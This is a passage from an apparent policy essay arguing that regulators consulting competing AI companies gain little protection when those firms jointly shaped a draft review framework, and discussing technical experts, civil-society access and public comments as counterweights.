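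This argument supports contact with several competing groups, but it is much weaker when the advisers want the same thing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for customers, but they edited the draft review framework together and all had reason to prefer a short, predictable review. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical experts in government and better access for civil society, either of which would give officials someone who could contradict the companies. Public comments, the subject of *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), also bring evidence to regulators and let critics answer a company's claims. Most critics could not comment usefully on the review framework because officials had not let them read it.
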